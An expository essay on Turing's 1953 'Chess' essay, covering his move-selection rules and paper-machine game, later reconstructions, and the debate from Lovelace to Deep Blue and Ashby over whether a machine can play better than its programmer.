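# Turing's 1953 "Chess" essay: can a machine play better than its programmer?

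## The 1953 essay and its rules for playing chess

Alan Turing's *Chess* (1953) is a short essay on how a computer could choose its moves in chess. Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, wrote out a full set of rules and recorded a game in which a person had followed them by hand. He then disputed the common saying that nobody can program a machine to play better than they play themselves, arguing that a machine could do so because of its speed. He then raised learning as a separate possibility.

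The essay appeared in *Faster Than Thought*, a survey of digital computing edited by B. V. Bowden. It was part of a chapter called "Digital Computers Applied to Games", whose other authors were Audrey Bates, Christopher Strachey and Bowden himself. Bowden did not make clear who wrote what, and a 1992 volume of Turing's collected works mistakenly credits Turing with the whole chapter. Turing's typescript shows which part he wrote. King's College, Cambridge, holds its ten undated sheets, which have handwritten corrections, under the title *Digital computers applied to games*. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who later edited the typescript, found many small differences from Bowden's text and one large difference in how the sample game ends.

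### Six questions

Turing began by listing four things someone might mean by asking whether one could make a machine to play chess. He added two questions "unconnected with chess" that he expected readers to have in mind anyway.

- (i) Could it obey the rules, by making random legal moves or telling a legal move from an illegal one? Certainly.
- (ii) Could it solve chess problems, such as whether White can force mate in three? Certainly, and if nobody had done it yet, that was only because they had something better to do.
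- (iii) Could it play a reasonably good game, finding a passable move in an ordinary position after two or three minutes of calculation? Yes, but a higher standard of play would need a more complex machine and perhaps a more ingenious designer.
- (iv) Could it improve its play from game to game by profiting from experience? Turing believed so. He knew of no really convincing argument for the belief and certainly of none against it.
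- (v) Could it answer questions so well that nobody could tell its answers from a man's? He gave the same reply as for (iv).
- (vi) Could it have feelings? He would never know, any more than he could be quite certain that another person felt as he did.

In November 1951, Dietrich Prinz of the engineering firm Ferranti had a program running that solved mate-in-two chess problems on Manchester University's Ferranti Mark I computer. It tried every move until it reached a solution, and it was considerably slower than a human player.

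The essay is mostly about (iii). Turing wrote no program for it, and he justified this by the principle that if one can explain "quite unambiguously in English" how to do a calculation, using mathematical symbols where necessary, then one can program any digital computer with enough storage to do it. He admitted that the principle has no clear-cut proof. Copeland identifies it as a form of the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can carry out any systematic method of calculation. Given this principle, Turing only had to state in English how to pick a move. He could also test his rules without a computer, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out written rules exactly as a computer would. Turing called this arrangement a paper machine.

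### Looking ahead and working back

A machine with infinite speed and unlimited storage could play chess by a simple rule. It would follow every possible continuation to the end of the game. There are finitely many, provided a draw is compulsory after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. It would then work backwards, marking each position "win", "draw" or "lose" for White. With White to play, it would mark a position "win" if some move leads to a "win", "draw" if no move does but some move leads to a "draw", and "lose" otherwise. With Black to play, it would swap "win" and "lose" in this rule. White would then choose the move that leads to the best-marked position. This works for noughts and crosses, but Turing thought it of "merely academic interest" for chess. He also pointed out that even where the rule works, it is a poor way to beat a weak opponent, because it doesn't try to exploit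 likely mistakes.

Human players do something similar on a small scale. They follow some continuations for a few moves and stop when a position seems too bad, or occasionally too good, to need more thought. Working through possible moves and replies before choosing a move is called look-ahead search. Its depth is usually given in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply are two plies. A search that stops before the game ends also needs an evaluation, a rule that scores how good a position is for one side.

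The working back is then the same as before, with numbers in place of "win", "draw" and "lose". White takes the highest number and Black the lowest, a procedure programmers call minimax. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to positions worth 1.2 and 0.9 to White; after the second, to positions worth 1.1 and 1.0. Black will choose the reply worth 0.9 after the first move and the reply worth 1.0 after the second, so White should play the second move, even though the first offers the highest of the four values.

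In Turing's first sketch, the machine searched every line to a depth of four plies. With thirty legal moves at each turn, that is 810,000 sequences, most of them not worth considering. He wanted the machine to search the promising ones more deeply.

### The rules

Under Turing's rules, the machine examines every move by White and every reply by Black. After that, it follows only "considerable" moves, meaning moves worth considering. A move is considerable if it gives checkmate, captures an undefended piece, captures a more valuable piece with a less valuable one, or recaptures after a considerable capture. A position with no considerable moves is "dead", and the machine evaluates it. Chess programs still use a similar method, called quiescence search, to avoid evaluating a position halfway through an exchange.

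The evaluation counts material: a pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. The value of the position is W/B, where W is the total for White's pieces and B the total for Black's. Turing preferred the ratio to the difference W − B because the difference gives the side that is ahead no reason to exchange pieces. If White has 20 points and Black 17, exchanging queens reduces the totals to 10 and 7. The difference stays at 3, but the ratio rises from 1.18 to 1.43, so the machine will choose the exchange, as a sensible player with an advantage usually does.

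Neither side has to make an available considerable move. If White is to play, the position is worth the greater of its value as it stands and the best result from a considerable move. If Black is to play, it is worth the lesser of the two.

In a quiet opening most moves win and lose nothing, W/B stays at 1, and dozens of moves tie. Turing broke ties by "position-play value", which the machine reads off the board straight after its own move, with no search at all. It is the sum of these contributions:

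| What the machine counts | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Queen, rook, bishop or knight | square root of the number of moves it can make, with a capture counting as two |
| Rook, bishop or knight | 1.0 for a defender, and 0.5 more for a second |
| White king | square root of its moves other than castling, minus the same sum for an imaginary queen on its square (a measure of exposure) |
| Castling | 1.0 for keeping the possibility, 1.0 more if it is possible next move, 1.0 more for doing it |
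| White pawn | 0.2 for each rank advanced, 0.3 if a piece other than a pawn defends it |
| Black king | 1.0 for a threat of checkmate, 0.5 for check |

Because of the square root, each additional move available to a piece adds less to its score. The first adds 1.0 and the tenth adds 0.2.

The machine's second move in the recorded game shows how the sum is calculated. Each side had advanced its king's pawn two squares, and the machine, playing White, now moved its queen's knight from b1 to c3 (letters name the files from White's left, numbers the ranks from White's side). This raised the knight's number of moves from two, worth 1.4, to five, worth 2.2, for a gain of 0.8. The knight also gains a second defender, for 0.5. The queen's rook, which had no moves, now has one, for 1.0. Because the knight has left b1, the rook also becomes a second defender of the queen's bishop, for another 0.5.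 The knight now defends the king's pawn, for 0.3. The total is 3.1, which matches Turing's figure. He marked it with an asterisk to show that every other move scored lower.

### The recorded game

The machine had White against "a weak player who did not know the system". *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) identifies the player as Alick Glennie, a colleague of Turing's, and places the game in Manchester in 1952. Turing worked out the machine's moves himself, taking from fifteen minutes to over half an hour on each. The machine lost in 29 moves.

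It does so in both versions of the essay, but the two games differ from move 21. The typescript's game ends in checkmate. In the printed game, White's queen takes a pawn, Black pins the queen against the king, and White resigns. Friedel and Kasparov assume that Turing later corrected the typescript's moves to the printed ones. They also found the typescript's last moves illegal or senseless, apparently because they misread the old notation, which counts Black's ranks from Black's side of the board. Read that way, the moves are legal and end in checkmate.

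Turing's own notes on the game are harsh. On moves 7 and 8 the machine pushed its two rook's pawns two squares each, and he called these "most inappropriate moves from a positional point of view". Both pushes follow from the scores in the table. The first earns 0.4 for the pawn and 0.7 for the extra squares it opens to the rook behind, and no other available move scored 1.1. At move 15 Black's knight attacked a bishop and an advanced pawn at once, and Turing noted: "The fork is unforeseen." He wrote "Heads in the sand!" when White replied by attacking a bishop with its rook instead of dealing with the fork.

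The machine misses forks because it does not check what Black is threatening to take next. After Black's reply it is White's turn in the analysis, and if White has no good capture, the machine evaluates the position as it stands. Turing knew about this flaw and left it in, since he did not claim that the rules were particularly good. He also thought they were futile in the endgame, which he wanted a separate system to handle, and he called the rules a caricature of his own play.

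### Turochamp, and how closely Turing followed his rules

The name "Turochamp", often used for the 1953 rules, belongs to a system that Turing devised with the economist David Champernowne in the late summer of 1948. Champernowne described it in a 1980 letter to the magazine *Computer Chess*, warning that his memory was weak. As he recalled it, a pawn counted 10, a knight or bishop 30, a rook 50 and a queen 100. Each extra square that a piece could move to counted 1, castling 3, and a rook reaching the seventh rank perhaps 4. These were combined into a single estimate of White's net advantage, so ten squares of mobility could make up for a lost pawn, whereas mobility only breaks ties under the 1953 rules. Champernowne's wife, a beginner, played against the system and lost. Turing began to code it for the Ferranti Mark I but never finished.

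Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* also describes a chess-playing paper machine. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, treat the report as a source of his later imitation game. In the experiment it describes, a rather poor player plays an opponent in another room, who is either a second poor player or someone operating the paper machine. Turing thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which, and said he had done a less idealised form of the experiment.

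In 2004 the software company ChessBase turned the 1953 rules into a working program, but it did not reproduce the Glennie game. It departed from Turing's moves in ten places by Friedel and Kasparov's count (eleven in their annotated score), starting with the first move. Turing advanced the king's pawn two squares, which scores 4.2. Advancing it one square scores 4.4 because the pawn earns 0.2 less but the king is less exposed, which is worth 0.4. Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, wrote his own version and got most of the same departures. Mathias Feist, who programmed the ChessBase engine, guessed that Turing saw the lost 0.2, assumed everything else was equal and didn't calculate the full score. Friedel and Kasparov compare such shortcuts to alpha-beta pruning, a later technique for skipping moves that cannot affect the result. The comparison is generous because the shortcut here changed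 which move came out best, which alpha-beta never does.

Donald Michie, a wartime colleague of Turing's, told Friedel to look for the bug in Turing himself, saying, "Alan did not care about details; he was interested in the general principle." Champernowne admitted that he and Turing had been "a bit slapdash" with the arithmetic. Friedel and Kasparov apply this remark to the 1952 game, but Champernowne's letter is about 1948.

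Still, some of the supposed slips may not be Turing's. He scored his fourth move, king's knight to f3, at 2.0, while Friedel and Kasparov make it 0.8. Their sum omits the double count for a possible capture and the second defenders that the knight and the king's bishop gain, and adding these gives 2.0. They also fault his fifth move for losing a pawn, in a line where a black bishop takes a defended knight. That capture is not on Turing's list of considerable moves, but he also described a dead position as one with "no capture or recapture or mate" available, and under that description the capture would count. Because the essay is ambiguous here, the fifth move is weak evidence of a slip. His fifteenth is harder to excuse, because it loses a pawn to a sequence of captures that the machine should have followed on either reading.

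A second reconstruction, PyTuroChamp, also differs from Turing's play. Its *Comparison to historical games* reports 12 mismatches in the 29 moves, and the best fit comes from a full search of two plies followed by captures, as the essay prescribes (Friedel and Kasparov speak of three). The two programs often choose different moves from each other, and PyTuroChamp's author suspects a bug in ChessBase's. But at seven moves both differ from Turing's choice, and at three of these (1, 22 and 27) they choose the same alternative. The choice between the ratio and the difference, which PyTuroChamp can also test, matters only at move 17 of this game. According to the modern program Stockfish, using the difference there leads to a winning move, while using Turing's ratio leads to one that reduces White's advantage to a draw.

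It is hard to say how strong the rules are when followed accurately. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, beat the ChessBase version in 16 moves at a Turing centenary conference in June 2012, as the University of Manchester reported in *Kasparov versus Turing* (2012). He guessed that the program could beat most amateurs at five seconds a move. Players now measure strength by Elo rating, which is calculated from results against rated opponents. A single loss to a "weak player" of unknown strength is not enough to calculate a rating for Turing's paper machine.

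## The view that a machine's ability comes from its programmer

Turing called his rules a caricature of his own play because they were a greatly simplified version of "an introspective analysis of my thought processes when playing". The machine made oversights very like his own, and he attributed both to choosing the wrong moves to follow up. He admitted that this might seem to support a "glib view" he often heard, that nobody can program a machine to play better than they play themselves.

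The case for this view is stronger than Turing let on. Someone writing rules for a chess machine can only use what they know about chess, and they will leave some of it out because players can't fully explain how they choose their moves. The machine follows the rules without adding any ideas, so it should play like its programmer, only somewhat worse. The paper machine fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because Turing set out to copy his own play. A program written that way will resemble its author whether or not programs in general have to.

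### Lovelace and Hartree

The mathematician Ada Lovelace expressed a similar idea in 1843, in her published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She began the last of them, Note G, by warning readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Its purpose was to help people use what they already knew. Turing later gave the name Lovelace objection to the claim that a machine originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to do.

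In Note F, Lovelace pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the operations to go through. She also imagined inventing formulas arbitrarily to get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she rated this as little more than "philosophical amusement". She expected the engine to do some work better than people because she thought it would eliminate errors of calculation. Her example was a comparison of about 295 coefficients for the moon's motion, as calculated by several astronomers. Fourteen differed in sign, and only 101 agreed in both sign and size.

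The physicist Douglas Hartree brought Lovelace's remark into the argument about electronic computers. In November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* to protest against the phrase "electronic brain". He explained his objection in his 1949 book, *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, in a passage that Bernardo Gonçalves reproduces in *Can machines think?*. Hartree argued that the phrase would make laymen suppose that a computer could think for itself, when in fact "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by the designer and the operator. He held that this was true even of instructions that involve a kind of judgement. He did not learn until after he wrote to *The Times* that Lovelace had made the same point. He also told *The Daily Telegraph* that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism".

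Hartree wrote that Lovelace's remark did not rule out equipment that could learn, but that the machines of the time did not seem to have this property. According to Gonçalves, Turing's writings on machine intelligence don't mention learning before November 1946, when newspapers interviewed him and Hartree about the computer that Turing was designing. Gonçalves concludes that Hartree's criticism helped to turn Turing towards learning machines, though the evidence for this is mostly the timing.

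Turing does not mention Lovelace in the 1953 essay, so connecting her remark with the saying about chess is an interpretation, but a well-supported one. Bowden, in *Faster Than Thought*, dates the essay to some months before November 1951, close to the BBC talk of May 1951 in which Turing discussed Lovelace by name. (If the recorded game took place in 1952, he must have added it later.) Turing had already used chess to answer a similar objection in 1948, and the essay ends with the same question about credit as that answer. Bowden gave Lovelace a prominent place in the book, with her portrait as the frontispiece and her paper as an appendix. His chapter on machine thought quotes her remark and Hartree's comment, then suggests that a machine could improve its chess by playing against itself. This is evidence of how Bowden saw the subject, not of what Turing meant.

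Lovelace's claim is also less closely connected to the chess saying than it first appears. She was talking about originating things, and a machine could play better than its programmer without having any new ideas.

### What follows from obedience

People who run the two together are usually combining three claims:

- A machine does only what its programmer orders it to do.
- The programmer knows what those orders will lead to.
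- The machine cannot perform better than its programmer.

Turing never disputed that machines do only what we order them to do. He said in 1951 that if a computer did anything else, that would be a mechanical fault. But a machine can follow its programmer's orders exactly and still play better than the programmer, with moves the programmer doesn't know in advance. The 1953 essay gives a rule for perfect chess, which works back from the end of every possible game. The rule is a complete set of orders and fits into a paragraph, yet Turing could not have said which first move it would choose, or whether it would find a win for White at all. A machine able to carry it out would also never throw away a won or drawn position, as Turing and every other human player sometimes did. Nobody could build such a machine, but an imaginary one is enough for this argument.

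Writing a chess machine's rules does not enable the programmer to foresee every move it will make. If it did, the programmer could play those moves and do at least as well as the machine, which is why the saying that a machine cannot play better than its programmer is tempting. Turing's own game is a good example of this lack of foresight. According to Friedel and Kasparov's reconstruction, he got the first move wrong, even though he had written the rules and was working through them on paper.

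### Turing's replies, 1947 to 1951

Turing gave his first reply in February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. He agreed that computers do only what people instruct them to do, and that so far people had given them only jobs they had thought out in detail. But he saw no reason to keep using them this way. He imagined a machine whose instructions allowed it to change those instructions when there was good reason to. After a while the instructions might be unrecognizable, and the machine might be getting the same type of result much more efficiently. Nobody would have foreseen this progress at the start. The machine would be like a pupil who had learnt a great deal from his master but "added much more by his own work", and Turing thought we would then have to call it intelligent.

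At this stage, Turing attached little weight to simply winning at chess, because he wanted a machine that could learn. He thought it would probably be quite easy to write instructions that could beat an average player. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had told him of winning games by rule of thumb, but did not say how skilled his opponents were. By the 1953 essay, Turing put more emphasis on speed than on learning.

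A machine that rewrites some of its own instructions as it learns still does only what its programmer ordered, because the rules for how it responds to experience never change. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing explained that learning changes only less important rules, which hold for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

In the 1950 paper, Turing also discussed Lovelace by name for the first time. He was in "thorough agreement" with Hartree that the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe that machines could learn. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that could learn. Turing suspected that neither Lovelace nor Babbage had thought of this.

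Turing then answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that people cannot be certain their own original work is not just the growth of a seed that a teacher planted. He had made a similar plea for fairness in 1947, when he argued that no man adds very much to the body of knowledge, so we should not expect more of a machine. He preferred a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." This was largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way, for example by assuming that two voltages were equal without checking.

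A critic could reply that Turing's surprise at a machine's results shows his own carelessness more than the machine's ability. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. His better argument is that the critic wrongly assumes that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to make. People who assume this see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". In chess, for example, everything else about the game follows from the rules, but a beginner who learns the rules in an afternoon doesn't see all that follows from them.

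*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) partially defends Lovelace on this point. It argues that human surprise depends on deeply internalised habits of behaviour and thought, which digital computers lack, so they can't experience anything new in the way that people do. This may be true, but it is about whether a machine can be surprised. A program without such habits could still surprise its programmer by finding a move that the programmer had missed.

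The objection has also been raised against language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) treats the complaint that these models "only replicate patterns" as a Lovelace-type assumption. It replies that researchers are often surprised when a model finds the same themes in their data as human researchers found. This reply is weaker than Turing's, because we would expect a program that replicates patterns to find what people have already found.

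At the end of the 1950 paper, Turing returned to Lovelace's objection. Someone using a computer for ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of what it is doing at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He added in a footnote that Lovelace's own statement doesn't contain the word "only".

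Turing went further in the BBC talk of May 1951. He agreed with Lovelace's remark as a description of how people were using computers, since a mathematician planned each calculation in advance. He also admitted that the rest of her passage tempts readers to add the word "only" to the remark. That reading is reasonable, because she went on to say that the engine has no power of anticipating truths, so the missing word is a weak argument by itself. Turing's better argument was that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but we need not know what the consequences will be, just as we can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

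*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) presents learning as Turing's way of meeting the Lovelace objection, and argues that machines with everything programmed in advance remain open to it. A passage it quotes from Turing supports this reading. He said that an elaborate enough machine could do well in any range of tests, but that people would see through it because it kept repeating one kind of mistake and could not correct itself. His chess rules have this defect, since they will miss the same fork every time it arises. Turing still used a fast machine that need not learn anything to answer the saying that a machine can't play better chess than its programmer, probably because the saying is only about how well the machine plays. If a machine with fixed rules beat its programmer, that would disprove the saying, even if Lovelace was right that such a machine originates nothing.

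### Swallowing a heavier animal

In the 1953 essay, Turing compared the chess saying with the statement "No animal can swallow an animal heavier than himself." As far as he knew, both were untrue. He thought people were easily bluffed into accepting such statements, partly because they assume there must be some slick way of proving them and don't like to admit they can't see it. Normal experience also supports both statements, and only exceptional cases refute them.

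Turing gave no example of an animal that swallows prey heavier than itself, but some snakes and deep-sea fish do. The slick proof that no animal can would presumably be that nothing can hold more than its own size. That proof fails because an animal's weight does not determine how far its jaws and stomach can stretch. The corresponding proof for chess would be that a machine can't have more skill than its programmer put into it. But the programmer puts in a set of rules, and how well the machine plays also depends on how much calculating it does with them.

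The comparison shows that a statement can sound obvious and agree with normal experience and still be false, but it does not refute the chess saying. For that, Turing needed an exception, and he proposed that the machine's speed "might" let it look a move further ahead than a man could in the same time. Hartree would have had trouble objecting, as Gonçalves points out in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, since he strongly emphasized the speed of computers himself. But while animals that swallow heavier animals already existed, no machine had yet beaten its programmer at chess, so Turing's exception was still a prediction. The Manchester computer took 15 minutes over its first mate-in-two problem, according to the account that Bowden printed after Turing's essay.

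### Who deserves the credit

Even if a machine can beat its programmer, one can still argue that the programmer deserves all the credit. Turing listed a version of this objection in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, that any intelligence in a machine is "nothing but a reflection of the intelligence of its creator". He compared this to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, but would not claim the results unless he had actually told them to the pupil. He would have foreseen the pupil's work only in very broad outline, not in detail. Turing thought that chess-playing paper machines already produced this kind of situation to a small degree, and that playing against one gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

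The 1953 essay ends on the same question. Turing suggested that someone might program a machine to search for new types of combination in chess. He asked who should have the credit if it found some that were quite new and that interested the programmer. He compared this to a Defence Minister ordering research into a counter to the bow and arrow, and asked whether the minister or the inventor of the shield should have the credit.

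Turing left the question unanswered, but he chose an example that favours the machine. The minister contributes only a goal, while the programmer of such a search would also decide where the machine looks and what counts as a good result. The fair answer surely depends on how much of the discovery was already in the orders. In a talk of about 1951, quoted in Gonçalves's *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Turing warned against arranging a machine's experiences so that it builds itself into a form somebody intended all along. He called this a "gross form of cheating", almost as bad as having a man inside the machine.

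None of this affects how well the machine plays. A chess coach may deserve most of the credit for a pupil's skill, but a pupil who now beats the coach every time is still the better player.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, argued over similar questions in the journal *Science* in 1960. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", Wiener rejected the common assurance that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He held that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, which makes them dangerous as well as effective. He warned that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it is doing too late to correct it.

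Samuel published a refutation a few months later. He insisted that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel still accepted that a machine could play better than its programmer, since his own draughts program had learned to play better than he did. He could hold both views because he counted every logical consequence of the program and its data as something already put in. In that sense, all of Euclid's geometry is already in the axioms, even though a student who knows the axioms may be unable to find a proof.

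Samuel's position is consistent, but it doesn't answer Wiener's worry about understanding a machine too late, because a programmer can be the source of everything a machine does and still fail to foresee what it will do. Samuel allowed one possible exception, for networks of artificial neurons with random connections. He accepted that their behaviour might be unpredictable and therefore dangerous, but the largest networks anyone could then build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain.

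## Beating the programmer by calculating further

Turing thought that the saying that a machine can't play chess better than its programmer could be falsified "quite simply by the speed of the machine", because looking one move further ahead can reveal a capture or a checkmate that a person would miss. This holds only if the programmer and the machine have the same amount of time. A programmer with unlimited time could work through the machine's rules on paper, as Turing did, and search deeper than the machine.

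Claude Shannon had made a similar suggestion in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, 1950). He wrote that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", though the designer could easily weaken its play if he got annoyed enough. In the *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, F. L. Stumpers reported that he had discussed Shannon's ideas with Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, and that they doubted even such a complicated machine would play better than an average club player. A machine of that standard could still beat a weaker programmer, and Friedel and Kasparov describe Turing as a fairly weak player.

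### What a 45-fold advantage buys

Turing warned that the effect of speed was "rather less than might be supposed". Computers were very fast at ordinary calculation, such as working out cosines, but had much less of an advantage in going through large numbers of cases. He estimated that counting the moves in a position with thirty possible moves might take a man 45 seconds and the machine 1 second.

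If a machine examines every move, each further ply multiplies the work by about thirty. A machine 45 times as fast can therefore search log 45 / log 30, or about 1.1, plies deeper in the same time. The table below applies Turing's two figures to such a search, counting only the time needed to list the moves.

| Depth of search | Positions to list moves for | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 1 | 45 seconds | 1 second |
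| 2 plies | 31 | 23 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 3 plies | 931 | 12 hours | 16 minutes |
| 4 plies | 27,931 | 15 days | 8 hours |

The machine finishes three plies in slightly less time than the person needs for two, so by Turing's figures it can just manage to look one ply further. "A move" must mean a move by one player, because looking a move and a reply further would require a machine 900 times as fast as the person. The person's 23 minutes for two plies is close to the time Turing spent on each move of the recorded game.

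Alpha-beta pruning increases the advantage by dropping a move as soon as one reply makes it worse than a move already examined, since how much worse doesn't matter. If the program looks at the best moves first, each extra ply multiplies the work by only about the square root of the number of moves. With thirty moves that is a factor of 5.5, so a machine 45 times as fast can search up to 2.2 plies deeper. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the best factor in typical chess positions at about 6.

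Even one ply can make a large difference. Ken Thompson measured this by having Belle, a chess machine he had helped to build, play itself at different depths. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, reports Thompson's result as a gain of about 200 Elo points for each extra ply. A player rated x Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. The expected score is therefore 78% with an advantage of 1.1 plies, or 220 Elo points, and 93% with 2.2 plies.

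These percentages apply to a program playing a copy of itself that searches less deeply, and human players are not much like that copy. Turing timed a man listing every legal move, but chess players consider only a few moves and may follow them much further than two plies. His argument is therefore strongest against somebody working through the machine's own rules by hand. Against a programmer who plays normally, the extra ply also has to make up for the parts of his judgement that the rules leave out. On Thompson's figure, an extra ply could make up for about 200 points.

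### Turing's own rules, searched deeper

One way to isolate the effect of speed is to run Turing's rules on a modern computer and let it search further. The ChessBase program needs less than five milliseconds to choose a move, according to Friedel and Kasparov, while Turing needed at least fifteen minutes. The program is therefore at least 180,000 times as fast, enough to search about 3.6 plies deeper even without pruning.

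The program was searching only two plies when Kasparov beat it in 16 moves in 2012. ChessBase's *Alan Turing plays Garry Kasparov at chess 58 years after his death* (2012) gives the score of the game, with three moves that the same program would have changed at five plies:

- On move 5 it put a bishop on d3, where Black could attack the bishop and the queen at once by advancing a pawn. It got only two pawns for the bishop. At five plies it advances its a-pawn instead.
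- On move 14 it advanced its b-pawn and let a black knight come to g4, threatening mate. At five plies it advances the f-pawn, which guards that square.
- On move 15 it moved a rook and allowed mate in two. At five plies it captures the knight, which costs it the queen but prevents the immediate mate.

The first mistake allows a fork, and the deeper search avoids it without anybody adding a rule about forks.

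Kasparov had also played two practice games against the program in his room the evening before. Searching five plies, it lasted 27 and 30 moves. Two informal games are not much evidence, and how long a program survives against a former world champion is a poor measure of its strength. But to refute the saying that a machine can't play better than its programmer, the program only has to beat Turing. He remained a weak player even after lessons from colleagues of grandmaster strength at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. If Kasparov was right that the program could beat most amateurs at five seconds a move, it would probably have beaten Turing.

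### Deep Blue

In the most famous test, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, 3½–2½ in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Schaeffer (2001) puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at 2. Being 100 million times faster lets the machine search 5.4 plies deeper if both sides examine every move, or 10.8 plies deeper with the best possible pruning.

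Copeland (2004) writes in *The Essential Turing* that Deep Blue could look ahead as many as fourteen turns of play. These turns must be plies (single moves by one player), because at 200 million positions a second, a well-pruned search of fourteen plies takes a few minutes, whereas searching fourteen moves by each player would take tens of thousands of years.

Deep Blue's builders relied on chess knowledge as well as speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, called speed "secondary" but still important. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the machine had 480 of them. The team passed over a faster design because it seemed too risky in the time left before the match. They put much of their effort into the evaluation, trying to cover everything that chess books say matters in a position and adding terms for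 the known weaknesses of computers. The evaluation had about 8,000 features, and people set most of the values by hand. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked with the team, and other grandmasters helped prepare the machine's openings.

None of these people played as well as Kasparov, whose rating was about 2800. Murray Campbell, the strongest player among the main engineers, was roughly of master standard, which Regan puts at 2200. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 2200 would score about 0.2 points in six games against one rated 2800, and that a strong grandmaster rated 2600 would score about 1.4. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points. Six games are too few to show that it was better than Kasparov, but they leave little doubt that it was better than its engineers, and it was probably better than the grandmasters who advised them.

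### The bulldozer objection

According to Copeland, the linguist Noam Chomsky said that a computer beating a grandmaster is about as interesting as a bulldozer winning a weight-lifting competition. Copeland is sympathetic, and writes that computer chess has improved since Turing's day much more through better hardware than through advances in artificial intelligence. Turing expected chess programming to contribute to the study of human thought, but Copeland thinks the projects leading to Deep Blue taught us little or nothing about it. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, likewise credit the progress of chess programs mainly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimization.

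This is a reasonable complaint about chess as a way of studying intelligence, but it does not defend the saying that Turing attacked, which was only about how well a machine can play. A bulldozer can lift more than its designer, so someone who compares Deep Blue to a bulldozer has already accepted that a machine can beat the people who made it.

The comparison also makes the win look easier than it was. A bulldozer would win a weight-lifting contest without help from weight-lifters, but Deep Blue needed a great deal of human chess knowledge as well as speed. Schaeffer admired the human champions for holding out so long against such computing power. If Kasparov could stay that close to the machine while examining two positions a second, he must have been far better at judging which positions were worth examining and which were good.

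### Ashby's stricter test

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, asked whether a machine could also be better than its designer at this kind of judgement. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists two works by Ashby on the question from 1952. "Mechanical Chess Player" is a short talk he gave in March at the ninth Macy conference, part of a series of American meetings on cybernetics. "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" is a fourteen-page paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

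In the talk, Ashby distinguished outplaying a designer from merely beating him. He set aside machines that win by "sheer brute power of analysis". If the designer can see only three moves ahead, the machine is allowed to look only three moves ahead too. It can't work the position out completely, so it has to make judgements. To outplay its designer, it must make better judgements than he could have put into it. Turing's fast machine doesn't qualify, because all its advantage comes from looking further. Deep Blue doesn't qualify either, because it searched much further than its builders could and took most of its judgements from them and their advisers.

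Ashby still thought that a machine could outplay its designer through better judgement. The designer would only have to give the machine a way to produce new judgements and test them. These could come from a random source such as a Geiger counter, which clicks at unpredictable moments as radioactive atoms decay. Suppose a click makes the machine value a bishop at 4 pawns instead of 3½. The machine plays some games with the new value, keeps it if the results improve and drops it if they get worse. After many rounds of this process, which resembles natural selection, the machine might be using criteria that its designer had never thought of.

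Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked on John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, replied that randomness adds no information. He was right that a Geiger counter gives the machine no information about chess. Its clicks are unrelated to whether a bishop is worth more than a knight, and most random changes to a sensible set of rules will make it worse. The machine could just as well try the changes in a fixed order.

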